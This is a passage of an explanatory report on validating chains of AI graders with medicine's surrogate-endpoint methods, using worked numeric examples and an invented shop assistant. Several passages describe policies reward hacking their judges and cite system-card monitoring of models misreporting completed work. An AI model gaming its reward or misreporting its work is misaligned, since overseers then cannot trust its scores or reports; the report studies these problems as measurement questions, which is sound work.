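# Validating chains of AI graders with the methods medicine uses for surrogate endpoints

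## Stacked graders and surrogate endpoints: how the two correspond

Developers of AI language models often use one model to grade another. The model being trained or tested, called the policy, writes answers, and a second model, called the judge, scores them. The score stands in for the target outcome, which developers care about more but can measure less often, such as whether an answer is correct or whether it helped the user. Because judges make mistakes, developers check them, frequently against a larger or more trusted third model called the reference judge. People may grade a small sample at the top of this stack.

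A new blood-pressure drug can be approved for lowering blood pressure, without its makers having to count the strokes it prevents. Statisticians call a measure that stands in for the outcome of interest a surrogate endpoint, and they have developed methods for deciding when to trust one. A judge's score similarly stands in for the quality of a policy, so those methods are worth trying on judges.

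### How a judge's scores train a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy produces an output and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. Over many repetitions, the policy increasingly produces whatever earns reward, whether or not its developers wanted that.

For mathematics and code, a program can often supply the reward by checking the final answer or running tests. No program can do this for medical advice or a short story, so a judge supplies the reward instead. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy this way. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and the judge scores each from 0 to 9. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the scores are 4, 5,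 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The average is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.22, so the highest-scoring answer gets +1.63 and the lowest −1.63, and the policy moves towards the first and away from the second. Real scores in this setup are fractional, because each is an average of the marks the judge might give, weighted by their probabilities. The calculation doesn't use the target outcome, so an answer that the judge overrates moves the policy as much as one that deserves the same score.

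Some judges are reward models, which learn from pairs of answers labeled to show the better one and output a single number. Others are general-purpose language models with grading instructions in the prompt. Many developers now add a rubric, a list of written criteria with weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a general form in which the reward is the weighted sum of the scores on the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the judge decides yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight held by the criteria the judge credits. If three desirable criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the judge credits the first and third, the reward is 7 out of 10, or 0.7.

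### Why people cannot grade everything, and why a bigger model checks the judge

The first obstacle is volume. Liu and colleagues train for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, so a full run needs at least 1.2 million graded answers. A person who spent two minutes on each would need about 41,000 hours, or some twenty working years, while the run takes around 120 hours. Model judges can also be very cheap. *Autorubric* (2026), a paper on a framework for grading with rubrics, reports a small demonstration in which judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps.

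More money for graders would not fully solve the problem, because some outputs are hard for anyone to assess. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) lists machine code, corporate networks and changes with delayed effects, such as adding a new gene to an ecosystem. Outputs also become harder to assess as the policy becomes more capable. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) describes a "dependency trap" in which people want AI to extend their abilities where expert judgement is unreliable or scarce, yet need human judgement to know whether the AI is reliable there.

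When a judge does the grading, the same obstacles apply to checking the judge. Someone has to find out whether its grades are valid, and human experts are still slow and expensive. A stronger model is the obvious substitute for them, since it can grade thousands of answers in an afternoon and probably makes fewer mistakes than the judge.

Some developers use the stronger model as the judge from the start, but the usual reason not to is cost. Mahmoud and colleagues compare a small commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, with the much more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, and partly attribute the continued use of weak judges to the second model's higher running cost. Judges that reason at length before scoring are expensive even when they are small. Liu and colleagues reserve four computing nodes of eight GPUs each for such judges, as many as they use to train the policy. A common arrangement is therefore to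 have a cheap judge score everything and an expensive one score a sample.

The setup used by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI has all the layers. A policy with 7 billion parameters answers questions in medicine and science, and a single judge supplies the training reward. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marks some of the same answers on the same rubrics, for evaluation only. The team also compares the panel's marks with those of human graders, and it calls the panel "a stronger reference, not ground truth". Each step in such a chain, called a link here, relies on one measure predicting the next. The judge's marks must predict the panel's, the panel's must predict the human graders', and the human graders' must predict how good the answers really are.

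### Where stacked grading came from

The practice grew out of two lines of work. The earlier is reward modelling, in the form Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. A user gives feedback on a system's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the system trains on the reward model's output. The proposal assumes that a model can learn what users intend and that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it.

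For tasks beyond unaided human judgement, Leike and colleagues proposed a recursive version. A first agent trains on direct human feedback. It then helps the user evaluate a second, more capable agent, which helps with a third, and so on. In their example, an agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistant agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters' development. The user's share of the work shrinks with each level. They left open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next or whether training can reduce them. If the accumulation can be bounded, they suggested, an argument for the whole hierarchy could work like a proof by induction.

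In the recursive scheme, a person gives feedback at every level, with help. In today's stacks of judges, the reference judge often takes that person's place and people may see only a small sample of its marks, a difference that matters for validation.

The habit of treating a large model as the authority comes more from an experimental setup. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure how true quality changes as a policy is trained harder against an imperfect reward model. Measuring small effects at many points required a great many labels, and human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as the preferred one. They produced 100,000 such comparisons, held back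 a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against these smaller models. Because the gold model's scores defined true quality, they could check the true quality of any answer at any time.

Researchers still use this setup. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and train proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Liu and colleagues use the same setup, with GPT-OSS-120B as the "gold-standard" judge and judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters below it.

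This is a sound experimental method, because the question is how a policy behaves when its grader differs from a fixed standard, and any fixed standard will do. The word "gold" causes problems outside such experiments. A company may check its judge against a bigger model and report agreement with "gold" labels, but it can't treat the bigger model as correct by definition. The bigger model is another imperfect measure, and the company still needs evidence linking it to the target outcome.

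### What a surrogate endpoint is, and why medicine uses them

Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, describes surrogate endpoints as events in the course of a disease that researchers believe to be precursors of the outcome of primary interest. Her example of a well-accepted one is blood pressure. Patients can't feel the effect of lowering it, but by 1993 large trials that counted heart attacks and strokes had amply shown that lowering it reduces the risk of both. Because those trials came first, a later trial of a new blood-pressure drug had only to show that the drug lowers blood pressure.

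Trials use surrogate endpoints mainly because an earlier endpoint lets them finish sooner. A surrogate can also be cheaper, easier or less invasive to measure. It can also give a clearer comparison, because patients in a long trial may die of unrelated causes or switch to other treatments, which makes the treatments harder to compare. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) emphasizes outcomes that are rare or distant in time.

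Some invented numbers show how much rarity costs. Suppose that 2% of patients in the control arm of a trial (the group without the new drug) have a stroke, and that the drug cuts this to 1.5% in the treated arm. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula for the number of patients per arm is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

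where p₁ and p₂ are the two stroke rates. It gives about 10,800 patients in each arm. Now suppose the same drug lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg on average, and that readings vary between patients with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. The matching formula for averages is n ≈ 2 × 7.85 × (15/5)², or about 140 patients per arm, and the readings come in long before the strokes would.

Savings on that scale explain why surrogates have become so common. Roughly three in five of the new drugs that American regulators approved in the past two decades depended on surrogates, according to *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, guidance from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. Many current examples come from cancer medicine. *SurroPilot* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating surrogates, mentions the objective response rate,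 which is roughly the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount.

A surrogate's popularity is not evidence that it is valid, and ISPOR adds that most surrogates lack strong evidence that they predict real clinical benefit. Some have failed. Ellenberg recalls heart drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but were associated with higher mortality. In ISPOR's full report, Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues accept a surrogate as a trial's main measure once researchers have validated that it predicts benefit on the target outcome.

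### The correspondence

The parts of a drug trial and the parts of a policy comparison line up as follows.

| In medicine | In AI training and evaluation |
|---|---|
| Treatment, such as a new drug | Training run, or a change of prompt or model |
| Patient | Task the policy has to answer |
| Trial with a treated arm and a control arm | Comparison of the new policy with the old one |
| Surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure | Judge's score |
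| Clinical outcome, such as stroke | Target outcome, such as a solved problem |

"Intervention" here refers to both entries in the first row. Several researchers have drawn the comparison explicitly. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, written at Spotify, treats each product change as a trial and asks whether its effect on an offline test score predicts its effect on users. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, treat the judge's score as a surrogate for expensive labels and use a small set of those labels to correct it. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, adapt surrogate theory to a related problem, in which language models stand in for the human participants of an experiment.

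AI graders and surrogate endpoints are used for much the same reason, which is that the outcome of interest costs too much to measure routinely. Landesberg and Narayan give user satisfaction and expert judgement as examples of such outcomes. In their benchmark, the expensive label, which they call the oracle, costs sixteen times as much as the judge's score. The oracle label comes from GPT-5, so even the top of this chain is a model.

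The correspondence in the table is looser in a few places. In medicine, doctors can observe both the surrogate and the outcome, such as blood pressure and stroke, in the same patient. An AI judge scores a reply, but the outcome may be something the customer who read it does. Schultzberg points out that no single unit then has both an offline test result and a measure of user behaviour. One can still compare average effects, because every change to the policy affects both the scores and the users.

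Grader scores also differ from blood pressure in causation. High blood pressure contributes to strokes, so doctors have a physical reason to expect that lowering it will help. A higher score helps nobody by itself. Landesberg and Narayan therefore treat the score as a second measurement of the same reply rather than a cause of its quality, and they warn that the relation between score and quality can shift when a new policy writes in a different style. A policy in training also adapts to its judge, as a drug does not adapt to a blood-pressure cuff, and may raise its score without the improvement the score was meant to measure (reward hacking).

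Finally, the textbook case in medicine has one surrogate and one clinical outcome, while a stack of graders has several links in a row. The reference judge appears in two rows of the table because it is both the outcome that the judge should predict and a surrogate for what human experts would conclude.

### An invented example: the support assistant

The company and figures in this example are invented, but the setting resembles Schultzberg's illustration. An online shop runs a support assistant, a language model that replies to customers' messages. The assistant is the policy. The target outcome is that the customer's problem is really solved, so they do not have to write in about it again within seven days.

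Three graders mark replies as "resolved" or "not resolved". A small judge grades every reply during training and costs a tenth of a cent per reply. A large reference judge, which also reads the customer's order history and the shop's rules, costs five cents per reply. A panel of human experts, all senior support staff, costs ten dollars per reply. For a training run with 1.2 million replies, the small judge costs $1,200. The reference judge would cost $60,000 and the panel $12 million, so the shop sends the reference judge only a few thousand replies from each comparison and the panel a few hundred.

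A policy's score from any grader is the percentage of its replies that the grader marks as resolved. The effect of a training run is the new policy's score minus the old one's. Suppose the small judge scores the old assistant 62% and the new one 70%, an effect of eight percentage points. The shop has to decide whether to release the new assistant before it knows how the panel would score the full set of replies, or how many customers will write in again next week.

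## State what the scores are supposed to predict, and for which changes

Suppose the shop's expert panel marks 200 replies from the old assistant and 200 from the new one, and the small judge agrees with the panel on 90% of each set. The engineers might well report that their judge is validated and that the eight-point gain it measured is therefore real. The numbers below are consistent with that report.

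| | Panel marks resolved | Judge wrongly marks resolved | Judge wrongly marks unresolved | Judge marks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 124 (62%) | 10 | 10 | 124 (62%) |
| New assistant | 124 (62%) | 18 | 2 | 140 (70%) |

The judge makes twenty mistakes on each set. They cancel out on the old assistant's replies, but nearly all of them favour the new assistant on its replies, which accounts for the whole gain. Anyone with the panel's marks could discover this by comparing the two totals, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show it. Sampling error aside, a judge with 90% agreement can be up to ten points off in its score for each arm, and so up to twenty points off in the effect.

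### Writing the claim down

"Our judge is validated" becomes testable once its authors name the surrogate, the target, the class of interventions, the tasks covered and the decision that will rest on it. Schultzberg explains why the class and the target belong in the claim. A team that releases a change on its score alone needs to keep this risk small:

P(τ_Y ≤ 0 | X = x, C) ≤ α

Here τ_Y is the change's true effect on the target outcome, X is its measured effect on the score, C is the class of interventions and α is the risk the team will accept. With α at 5%, at most one in twenty changes released at that score gain should fail to help. To drop a change, the team needs a similar limit on the probability that it would have helped. A change that meets neither limit goes to a trial on users. The risk depends on C and the outcome as well as the grader, so a team can certify a grader only for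 a particular class of interventions and a particular outcome.

The shop has three links, and each needs its own entries.

| | Small judge to reference judge | Reference judge to panel | Panel to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Share of replies the small judge marks resolved | Share the reference judge marks resolved | Share the panel marks resolved |
| Target | Share the reference judge marks resolved | Share the panel marks resolved | Share of customers who do not write in again within seven days |
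| Changes | Training runs that use the small judge's score as reward | The same | The same |
| Tasks | Questions about orders and refunds | The same | The same |
| Decision | Continue or stop a run | Propose a new assistant for release | Release it without a trial on customers |

The shop wants to be able to write "the same", but its evidence may well have gaps. For example, the panel may have marked replies only after hand-written prompt changes, in which case the middle column has no evidence about training runs yet.

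The class of changes is probably the hardest entry to get right. Schultzberg assumes that past changes and the next one are independent draws from the same population, and calls this the strongest assumption in his paper. A narrow class may contain only a handful of past changes to learn from, but the changes in a wide class are less likely to all share one relation between score and outcome. Training runs and prompt edits probably belong in separate classes, because a policy in training adapts to its judge, while an engineer who rewrites a prompt may never have looked at the scores. The team should fix the class in advance, because otherwise it can redefine the class to exclude changes that went badly.

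### Four meanings of "valid"

Schultzberg distinguishes four claims that people make about a set of tests and ties only the last to the release decision. The other decisions in the table follow from what each kind of evidence measures.

| Level | Unit | Typical evidence | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-level | One output | Agreement between judge and people | Accept, reject or flag that output |
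| Cross-system | One model | The tests and people rank a set of models alike | Choose among models like those in the set |
| Unit-level | One user within a trial | Score and outcome for the same user | Interpret the score within that trial |
| Trial-level | One intervention | Effects on score and outcome for many past changes | Release or drop a new change on its score |

In this report's terms, the trial level is intervention-level surrogacy.

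Cross-system evidence compares whole models, as a release decision does, but the models in such a ranking usually differ a great deal. A judge that can distinguish a weak model from a strong one may still be unable to distinguish last week's assistant from this week's.

Unit-level evidence bears on the Prentice criterion, which requires that the outcome not depend on the arm once the score is known. Ordinary offline tests cannot check this because they score replies, not customers. The shop could make the check possible by grading live replies and recording which customer received each one.

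Even then, Schultzberg proves, unit-level surrogacy can hold in every past comparison while the effects on the score give no information about the effects on the outcome. Suppose a high score goes with fewer repeat contacts when a change concerns refunds, but with more when it concerns deliveries. The score could carry all the relevant information within each comparison, yet the shop couldn't tell whether the next gain in score meant fewer or more repeat contacts unless it knew which kind of change it had made. Conversely, effects on the score can match effects on the outcome exactly across every change, even though the Prentice criterion fails within each one.

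### What health agencies and regulators ask for

Health technology assessment agencies advise on whether a health system should pay for a treatment. Many of them grade surrogates by the Ciani framework, which has three levels, with level 1 the strongest. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework, using kidney disease as an example.

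- Level 3 is biological plausibility. The surrogate lies on the path from the disease to the outcome.
- Level 2 is an association between surrogate and outcome in individual patients.
- Level 1 is an association between treatment effects on the surrogate and treatment effects on the outcome, from randomised trials.

The rate at which the kidneys lose their filtering capacity meets all three. Patients cannot reach kidney failure without losing that capacity, those who lose it faster are more likely to go on to kidney failure, and in data from 66 trials the treatments' effects on three-year loss explained 97% of the variation in their effects on the clinical outcome. The 97% somewhat overstates the relationship, because the clinical outcome included very low filtration itself, along with dialysis and transplants. An AI judge may likewise look better than it should when it is tested against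 a reference judge from the same model family.

For a grader, level 3 would mean that the judge has what it needs to tell a good answer from a bad one. The shop's small judge never reads the order history, so its level 3 evidence is weak whenever the right answer depends on the order. Output-level agreement is level 2 evidence, and evidence at Schultzberg's trial level is level 1.

Two sample justifications in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) show how much levels 2 and 1 can differ. One set of trials measured whether a drug cut parathyroid hormone by at least 30%. The investigators cited observational studies in which patients with very high levels of the hormone had more deaths, cardiovascular events and fractures. Such patients may be sicker in other ways, so the studies don't show whether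 lowering the hormone helps. For blood pressure, Manyara and colleagues wrote the justification themselves, drawing on a published trial and the meta-analysis it cited. In that analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, larger reductions in blood pressure brought proportionally larger reductions in risk.

The 123 earlier trials behind the blood-pressure evidence all tested drugs, but the trial in question tested renal denervation, a procedure on the nerves around the kidneys. Manyara and colleagues therefore add that the link still needs evidence for denervation. Taylor and colleagues make the same point about cholesterol, which predicts cardiovascular deaths well for statins and apparently less well for fibrates, another class of drug. Under the Ciani framework, evidence may fall short of level 1 if it comes from a different disease, treatment class or comparator. A strict reader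 would likewise ask which kind of change, which tasks and which baseline policy the evidence for a judge covers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts surrogates by the use they can support. A *validated* surrogate has strong clinical evidence that effects on it predict a specific benefit, and in principle full approval requires one. A surrogate *reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit* has a good rationale but less evidence, and can support accelerated approval, a provisional route for serious conditions. A *candidate* surrogate is still under evaluation. The agency's public table lists more than 100 surrogates by disease and type of approval. For example, it lists filtration rate for full approval of treatments for chronic kidney disease. The FDA calls a biomarker's stated purpose its context of use.

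Assessment agencies are less consistent in practice than these schemes suggest. Taylor and colleagues cite an analysis of 291 reports from nine agencies. Sixty-one of the reports relied on surrogates, and the agencies varied widely in how they weighed the evidence. A developer who borrows the levels will still have to justify the level they assign to a particular grader.

### Two published statements, taken apart

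In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) use an optimiser to rewrite a model's standing instructions to raise its reward. They ask whether the rewritten instructions openly describe reward hacking, and whether they do so more often than the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. Model judges decide whether an answer hacks the reward and whether the instructions or reasoning disclose it.

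To check these judges, two people each supplied 120 labels. The judges agreed with 88% of them, or about 211 of 240, and the annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time. The authors also give Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement at 50%, the judges' 88% gives (0.88 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.76, the value in the paper.

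This is good output-level evidence, because a person can settle whether a text mentions a hack by reading it, so the check needs no long chain behind it. But the paper's main finding compares optimised instructions with written reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll observe that the instructions describe the hack in detail, while the reasoning tends to mention it in passing. A judge could plausibly miss more of the passing mentions, which would exaggerate the difference. If the 88% held separately for both sorts of text, each measured rate could be up to 12 points off, and errors could account for a gap of up to 24 points. Separate false-positive and false-negative rates for instructions and for reasoning would narrow that range. Biddulph and Carroll do not present the check as evidence about rankings of models or about effects across interventions, and the sentence that reports it covers the judges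 of hacking and of admission, not the judges behind what the paper calls true reward.

The second statement comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a system card being a developer's report on its tests of a new model. OpenAI forecasts how often the new model will produce disallowed content. It takes past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, has the new model generate a new final reply, and labels the results automatically. OpenAI calls such forecasts imperfect but "still highly correlated with production outcomes".

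Here is the claim with its entries filled in:

- **Surrogate:** the rate of violations that the automatic grader finds in the simulation.
- **Target:** the rate it would find in live use.
- **Changes:** the replacement of one model by its successor.
- **Tasks:** ChatGPT conversations without images or other media, from users who let OpenAI use their data.
- **Decision:** whether the new model changes the overall risk.

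The scores are supposed to predict labels that themselves come from a grader. OpenAI warns that these labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, so whether they match real violations needs to be validated separately.

OpenAI reran GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and compared the results with its behaviour in live use. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as misreporting completed work. At a factor of 1.2, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be estimated as roughly 8 or 12. This is a useful test of the simulation, but it includes no intervention because both sets of results come from the same model.

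OpenAI refers to separate research for the correlation. A correlation between rates is weaker support than it sounds, because some kinds of violation are far more common than others, and those differences can keep the correlation high even when the forecast gets the changes wrong. Suppose three kinds of violation had rates of 200, 50 and 10 per 100,000 under the old model, the forecast for a new model is 180, 55 and 12, and the real rates turn out to be 220, 45 and 8. The correlation between the forecast and real rates is above 0.99, yet the forecast gets the direction of every change wrong.

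A better test would compare forecast changes with the changes that followed a release. OpenAI reports that it could not do this fairly for its GPT-5.5 forecasts, because it had since altered the simulation. In one encouraging case, a simulation of coding work inside the company predicted more serious misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, than from GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size. This is evidence at the intervention level, but it comes from only one intervention, and as Schultzberg notes, a single pair of effects is not enough to distinguish a stable relation from chance. OpenAI does not claim in the card to know the risk of error for the next release.

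The same card has another claim in nearly the right form. OpenAI writes that improvements on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, have been "much more predictive" of improvements on other held-out tests than improvements on older versions of HealthBench. The claim uses changes to predict changes, as a release decision requires, but the predicted changes are still in test scores. It leaves out the further link from those scores to whether clinicians or patients do better.

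OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states a context of use, though not by that name. The company simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and counted 34 serious flags for the new model, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It says the result is only an additional signal about risk inside the company and does not directly measure safety for outside users.

### When agreement on single outputs is enough

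Many scores are only descriptive, and some of these need no evidence beyond output-level agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that rates the severity of transcripts of coding work, and people mainly review those rated 3 or 4. The monitor gave a rating of 3 or higher in 97.6% of cases on 21 transcripts that people had put at level 3, and in 69% of cases on 63 borderline ones. This is the right kind of evidence because the decision to review is made for one transcript at a time, but 21 transcripts is a small sample and recall doesn't count false alarms.

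An average needs a bit more evidence. If the shop reports that its assistant resolved 62% of last month's queries, it should know how often the judge errs in each direction on a random sample of that month's replies, because errors that mostly go one way shift the percentage. People will usually also compare averages. If next month's figure is 70%, somebody will compare it with the 62%, and the shop will then be estimating the effect of whatever it changed in between. Output-level evidence is enough if nobody would ever act on such a difference, but then the shop has little apparent reason to pay for the scores.

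### A reporting checklist for a grader

CONSORT-Surrogate is a checklist for reports of trials whose main measure is a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues built it from a literature review, a survey of specialists and patients in 30 countries, and a consensus meeting. They cite an analysis in which only 37 of 109 such reports discussed whether the surrogate was valid. Authors who follow the checklist state what evidence they have that the surrogate is valid, or state that they have none. The checklist doesn't prescribe a method of validation.

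In its companion for trial plans, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) also ask investigators which other surrogates they considered, to discourage them from picking a convenient one without a reason. The list below gives the items that carry over to graders, with entries the shop might honestly make today.

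| Item | What to report for a grader | The shop's entry |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT 1b.1, 2.1 | The surrogate and the target, in the summary and the introduction | The small judge's "resolved" rate stands in for customers not writing in again within seven days |
| CONSORT 6a.1 | Why the grader replaces the target | Training needs 1.2 million marks at once |
| SPIRIT 12.2 | Other graders considered, and the reason for the choice | The reference judge, rejected for training because of its cost |
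| CONSORT 6a.2 | Evidence of validity, and whether it covers these changes and tasks | 90% agreement with the panel on 200 replies per arm; nothing across training runs |
| CONSORT 7a.1 | Whether the sample was large enough to detect a gain that predicts a benefit | Smallest such gain unknown |
| CONSORT 17a.1 | The effect on every component of a combined score | Not applicable; a rubric score would need each criterion |
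| CONSORT 22.2 | Harms that the test could miss | Refunds that break the shop's rules |
| CONSORT 22.3 | Plans to check the target outcome | Give half of customers the new assistant for a month and count repeat contacts |
| CONSORT 26.2 | Access to paired scores and outcomes | None yet |

The shop should write its entries for the target, the choice of grader and the follow-up before training starts. Once the engineers have seen which grader gives the new assistant the largest gain, they can no longer show that they chose it for another reason.

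## Test one judge within a single comparison of two policies

The panel's marks on both sets of replies showed that the gain measured by the small judge was an error. A developer who has such marks for both policies can also test whether the judge's verdict accounts for the whole difference in quality between them. Statisticians devised a test of this kind for single drug trials and have since found several faults in it.

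### Prentice's criterion

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a valid surrogate in 1989. Weir and Taylor (2022) quote it in *Informed decision-making*, their review of later methods. In plain terms, a surrogate is valid if a sound test for a difference between the arms on the surrogate is also a sound test for a difference on the true outcome. Anyone who found that two policies had the same pass rate could then conclude that they were equally good.

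Researchers usually check the definition by breaking it into four conditions. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) lists them. Let Z be the arm (old or new policy), S the judge's verdict and Y whether the output is truly good.

1. The change of policy affects the verdict: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
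2. The change of policy affects quality: P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y).
3. The verdict is informative about quality: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).
4. Once the verdict is known, the arm adds no information about quality: P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

The fourth is the Prentice criterion. Suppose experts mark outputs from both arms of a comparison and find the following.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 60% | 80% |
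| Truly good, among passed outputs | 90% | 90% |
| Truly good, among failed outputs | 30% | 30% |
| Truly good, overall | 66% | 78% |

The last row follows from the others:

Old: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.66

New: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78

The criterion holds because, in both arms, an output that passes has a 90% chance of being good and one that fails has a 30% chance. The pass rate rises by 20 points, and multiplying that by 0.60, the difference between the two chances, gives a 12-point rise in quality. As long as both arms share these chances, the policies differ in quality if and only if they differ in pass rate, which is Prentice's definition of a surrogate. On a scale from 0 to 9, a difference in scores may not bring a difference in quality, since a policy could earn more 9s and more 2s and end up with the same average quality. Prentice therefore added a condition that any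 effect on the surrogate must also change the average outcome.

If instead only 80% of the new policy's passed outputs are good, its quality is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 70%. The judge's measured gain is still 20 points, but quality improves by 4 points instead of 12.

### How much of the effect the score explains

Few judges will meet the criterion exactly, so it is natural to ask how nearly one does. The best-known answer is the proportion of treatment effect explained, which Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1992. With β for the total effect on quality and β_S for the effect that remains after adjusting for the verdict, it is

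PTE = 1 − β_S / β

In the regression that Bujkiewicz and colleagues describe, β_S = β − αγ, where α is the effect on the pass rate and γ is the difference in quality between passed and failed outputs within an arm. The proportion is therefore αγ / β, which in the table above is 0.20 × 0.60 / 0.12 = 1.

The formula can give results below 0 or above 1. In the second case, where 80% of the new policy's passed outputs are good, γ averages about 0.56 across the arms and β is only 0.04, so the "proportion" is 2.8. If only 70% were good, the new policy's quality would fall to 62% while its pass rate rose (an instance of the surrogate paradox), and the proportion would be about −2.6. Either figure is hard to interpret without the effects used to calculate it.

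The measure is also unstable, because it divides by an effect that may be small and poorly measured. If the developer has 500 expert marks per arm and the criterion holds, the estimate of the leftover effect β_S has a 95% margin of about ±4.5 points. For a true gain of 12 points, the estimated proportion could plausibly range from 0.6 to 1.4. For a true gain of 2 points, the range is roughly −1.3 to 3.3, even ignoring the uncertainty in the 2-point gain. Small gains most need a careful test, so I expect the leftover effect, reported in points with its interval, to be more useful than the proportion.

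### Why a clean result is weak evidence

The fourth condition is an equality, which a significance test can't establish. The test can only fail to find a difference, and it usually does fail when the sample is small. For example, in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026), six models answered questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists under six prompts, and an automatic scorer flagged answers containing unsupported claims. A second model supplied reference labels for 48 answers per prompt. The scorer wrongly flagged 1 of 38 sound answers (2.6%) under one prompt and 7 of 21 (33.3%) under another, yet a test across all six prompts did not reject equal rates (p = 0.105).

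A better approach is to decide in advance how large a leftover effect would be tolerable and require the whole confidence interval to lie within that limit. In the first worked example, a margin of ±1 point would take about 10,000 expert marks per arm. At the shop's price of ten dollars a mark, the two arms would cost $200,000.

Factors that affect both the surrogate and the outcome create a different problem, which a larger sample does not solve. A trial randomises patients to arms, not to values of the surrogate. In an invented example, a drug protects patients only by controlling their blood pressure, and half the patients exercise. Without the drug, 60% of those who exercise and 20% of the others have controlled pressure; with the drug, 90% and 70% do. The chance of staying well is 50%, plus 20 percentage points for controlled pressure and another 20 for exercise.

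| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure controlled | 40% | 80% |
| Stay well, among controlled | 85% | 81% |
| Stay well, among uncontrolled | 57% | 55% |
| Stay well, overall | 68% | 76% |

All of the drug's benefit comes through blood pressure. Even so, patients who take it do worse within each row of the comparison, because the drug brings many people who don't exercise into the controlled group. The criterion fails, and the proportion explained is about 1.4. In the causal diagrams associated with Judea Pearl, blood pressure is a "collider" because both the drug and exercise affect it. Adjusting for a collider creates an association between its causes, even when randomisation had made them independent.

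Weir and Taylor describe Joffe and Greene's distinction between two families of methods. The first combines the treatment's effect on the surrogate with the surrogate's effect on the outcome, which must be causal. Joffe and Greene put Prentice's criterion in this family. The second measures how well treatment effects on the surrogate predict treatment effects on the outcome, usually across many trials (intervention-level surrogacy), so it does not need to adjust for the surrogate.

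A judge's score does not cause quality; the two are correlated only because both depend on the output and the task. Suppose most of the passed outputs in the first example answer easy questions. If a new policy gives confident but wrong answers to hard questions and the judge passes them, the 90% would fall. Marks from both arms would reveal this in the current comparison, but a clean result there gives little assurance about the next policy. Bujkiewicz and colleagues regard it as established that a single trial is not enough to validate a surrogate.

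### When the judge is less accurate on one arm

The Prentice criterion starts from the verdict and asks how good the output is. One can also start from the output and ask how often the judge gets it right. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If p is the share of outputs that are truly good, the pass rate is

pass rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

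In Schultzberg's example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and true quality rises from 63% to 65%. If both rates are the same for the two policies, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. That factor is 0.85 here, so the measured gain is 1.7 points instead of 2.0, which is too small but in the right direction.

Now let sensitivity on the new policy's outputs be 0.87, perhaps because the policy writes in a style that the judge likes less.

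Old: 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55%

New: 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.30%

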